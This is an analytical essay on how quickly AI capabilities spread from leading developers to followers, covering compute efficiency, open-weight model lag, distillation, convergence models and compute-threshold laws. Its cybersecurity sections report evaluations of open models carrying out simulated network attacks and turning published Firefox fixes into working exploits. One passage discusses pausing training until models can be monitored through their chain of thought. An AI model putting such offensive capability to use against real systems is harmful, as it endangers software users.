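The "coding elite" includes the people who run and fund all these companies, so rivalry among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doesn't take power away from the group. Chan and colleagues' second concern has little to do with the cost of training. More agentic systems could take over work that algorithms could not previously do, such as running a business or deciding a country's economic policy. A price war would make such systems cheaper for customers, but the same group would still design them.

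## How quickly does capability spread beyond the leading developers?

The largest laboratories keep their position only as long as others cannot build or obtain comparable systems, and any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Such savings come from cheaper chips as well as better methods, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects they have.

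More efficient training methods let more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and let each developer reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). Such a method may let a university reproduce last year's best model, but the largest developer can also use it, with a far bigger budget, to train a model better than any before.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large developer is the first to reach a new capability, such as finding flaws in software, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer can do considerably more.

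The leading developers have raised their budgets fastest and become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, so other developers get new methods later, through leaks, independent rediscovery or staff who change jobs. Followers can catch up more easily where useful performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so no budget can buy much of a lead. But where only the winner gets paid, as in high-speed trading, even a tiny advantage can be valuable.

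### How long catching up should take

Suppose a developer has one-hundredth of the leader's compute. If its effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it matches today's frontier after ln(100) / ln(g) years.

| Improvement in methods per year | Growth in the follower's compute per year | Years to match today's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | none | 4.2 |
| 6× | none | 2.6 |
| 3× | 5× | 1.7 |

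The leader will have advanced by then. If its compute also grows fivefold a year and both developers have the same methods, the follower in the last row stays 1.7 years behind. If the follower's compute stays constant instead, and the shared methods improve threefold a year, the lag grows by about seven months every year.

### The measured lag

Actual lags are much shorter. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on its capabilities index since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months.

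A smaller gap in compute explains part of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If both sides' compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold gap produces a lag of about ten months. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the lag is about seven months, still longer than four months.

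Individual models have caught up faster than these rates imply. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on the index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, an 11-fold reduction would take more than two years. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be several times too high for better methods alone to explain how quickly Kimi caught up.

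A four-month lag can also coincide with a large gap in ability, because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. The best closed models may have improved much further since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, run by Artificial Analysis. This matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. These comparisons also use release dates, and laboratories use some models internally before releasing them, so outsiders are further behind the best existing system than the published lags suggest.

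### How followers catch up

Followers can take a shortcut by distilling a rival's model, which means training their own models on its outputs. Google has long complained of this. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out how it reasons.

Distillation could be especially useful for agents, since reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from in each attempt at a long task. A model that trains on another system's successful attempt has an example to imitate at every step. It doesn't have to discover the solution, and its developer doesn't pay for the failed attempts. But other developers can only copy a system they can query, so a laboratory that delays a release or restricts access also delays its imitators.

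Followers can also copy methods, and they know where to look once a developer announces that a method works. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post, compares models on the WeirdML benchmark. The largest version of Llama 3, an open-weight model, took more than a year to match GPT-4's performance. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, followed four months later. GPT-4's lead came largely from scale, and Meta used even more training compute than OpenAI to match it. The lead of o1 came from a new training method that cost DeepSeek little to apply. These cases suggest that rivals can copy an insight faster than a large training run, though two cases don't establish a rule and DeepSeek already had a strong base model. If so, reliance on scale protects the leaders, as Chan and colleagues' argument requires.

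Some of the catching up may be an artefact of the tests. A developer that wants to look competitive can train on tasks resembling the public benchmarks and neglect everything else. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that the Artificial Analysis index probably doesn't represent the true frontier very well. It predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding, where training data are public and programs can check the answers, while the best closed models continue to become able to do new and more valuable tasks.

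### Does the short lag hold for long tasks?

The UK AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on short and long cybersecurity tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a single flaw in a website. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

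The upper figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The contrast between narrow tasks and the network was bigger for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't a leading model in cybersecurity even then.

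AISI's results on simulated networks are some evidence that open models are further behind on long agentic tasks than on short ones. AISI treats this as the weaker part of its results because it had only a few networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it failed to plan or because it lacked the skill for one particular step, and the networks had no active defenders.

Later evidence on cybersecurity points to a similar or larger lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that K3 set a new record for open models but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin on offensive tasks,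 and suggests distillation as a possible reason. A distilled model can learn only from what its teacher model writes, and a closed model with effective safeguards will refuse to write many attacks.

For ordinary office work, the lag may matter less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Price also matters. At advertised prices, AISI's full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A customer who can check the result might prefer many attempts by the cheapest model to a single attempt by the best one.

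### Meek models

Open-weight developers have far less compute than OpenAI, but they still spend many millions of dollars. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) considers a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run, and concludes that even this developer eventually almost catches up.

In their model, both developers start with the same $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Each year, chips get 1.4 times better and methods 2.8 times better for both of them. The leader's spending also grows 3.57-fold a year. The difference between their losses after t years is

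loss gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the 10²⁰ operations, 3.92 is the yearly improvement they share (1.4 × 2.8), and 14 is the leader's total yearly growth (3.92 × 3.57). The constants A = 1,070 and α = 0.155 come from a Chinchilla-type scaling law. These values give the following results.

| Years | Leader's spending on a training run | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
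| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap between leader and follower widens for 3.3 years, then shrinks even though the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. This is because the loss has a floor, and the leader nears it first and has little left to gain while the follower keeps improving. Gundlach and colleagues also express the gap as the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. At 95 per cent confidence, this is about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 220 after twenty years.

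The leader can't spend $110 trillion, roughly a year of world output, but the conclusion still holds because the gap closes faster if its spending stops growing sooner. The more serious problem is that a small gap in loss can mean a large gap in capability. Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on exam questions with a predicted loss only about 0.03 lower, so the gap of 0.09 after ten years is still a substantial lead.

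Gundlach and colleagues therefore look at exam scores too. Exam scores have a maximum, so the two developers again converge, but the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, as agentic tasks do. The data they found on real models are inconclusive. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models, but the gap for models with 7 billion parameters looked constant or growing.

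People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model a fixed inference budget can run grows ninefold each year. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year, though such a card still can't run 10,000 agents at once.

### When a small difference matters

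Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence argument has exceptions. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data may teach models things that human text doesn't contain, so the limit on how well models can predict that text may not cap what they can do. In a contest, a slightly better system may also win nearly every time by seeking out situations that its opponent handles badly.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a later paper by three members of the same MIT group and two colleagues, works out when the argument holds in general. It proves that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows. On a measure without a limit, assuming a reasonably regular curve, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of training compute. Log log C grows so slowly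 that squaring compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations raises it by only 0.69.

The success rate on a fixed task cannot exceed 100 per cent, but time horizon has no upper limit. Suppose two developers share the same methods, and the leader's compute grows 3.5-fold a year relative to the follower's. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, which would make the leader's horizon 17 times as long as the follower's within five years. If the follower has reached 8 hours by then, the leader has reached 136 hours. METR's curve converts these horizons into each developer's chance of success on a given task.

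| Length of task | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 99% |
| 160 hours | 7% | 47% |

People who give agents an hour's work at a time will soon hardly notice the difference between a leading developer's system and a follower's, but the same difference will matter a great deal to people who want to hand over a month's work. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect some uses of AI to stay concentrated and others to spread widely. They concede that even where the gap must eventually close, it may first widen for years.

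Many dangerous capabilities have a threshold beyond which further improvement adds little. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A better model might do it for less, but anyone can already download this one, and its developer can't withdraw it.

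The lag gives defenders time to prepare for such capabilities. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers should use it to find risks early, tell governments about them and build defences with their stronger models. That could work well for software, where a defender can use the same skill as an attacker to fix flaws, but it may not work in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to make.

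### Laws that count operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Gundlach and colleagues give the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

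Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can't know what the model will be able to do. An inspector can check the compute figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. A high compute threshold also spares universities and small companies from having to prove that their models are harmless. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest users of compute will probably encounter new dangers first, so overseeing them addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time.

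Better methods reduce the compute a capability needs, so it can fall below a fixed threshold. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations needs 27 times less compute after three years, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both the American and EU thresholds. If they improve tenfold a year, it needs a thousand times less after three years. GPT-4's level of capability has already fallen below the EU's threshold. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.5 scores 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 also falls below the American threshold.

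A government that wants to examine the most advanced models should raise its training-compute threshold as training runs grow, or it will spend its time on ordinary ones. One that wants to control a particular dangerous capability has to keep lowering the threshold, until the rule covers thousands of developers, so a single threshold can't serve both aims. A compute threshold can also miss distilled models, because the operations used to train a small model don't include those used to train the larger model it learned from.

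Testing what a model can do would be the most direct supplement to a compute threshold. AISI already runs such tests, but they come after training, and developers sometimes discover a capability only after release. Gundlach and colleagues mention regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead. These are much harder to count than chips, and a rule against spreading an algorithm would restrict ordinary scientific publishing.

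Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, and at the pace METR measured for 2026, the loss would reach that range in about five or six months.

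Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss doesn't go out of date when pretraining methods improve, because a model that reaches 0.70 with a tenth of the operations still reaches 0.70. But laboratories use different test data and tokenizers, so they would first have to agree on a common measurement, and a developer could stay above the limit by training on less material of the kind in the test. The limit would also have missed reasoning models, since o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o. Pachocki admits that loss leaves out such advances, which is one reason to combine it with other measurements.

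The Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept such a limit. The open-weight developers' answer matters a great deal if they are only four to seven months behind. If the leaders stopped at a loss of 0.70 and the open-weight developers carried on, someone might release a downloadable model beyond the limit in less than a year. It could take longer if they depend heavily on distillation, because they would have no better model to copy.
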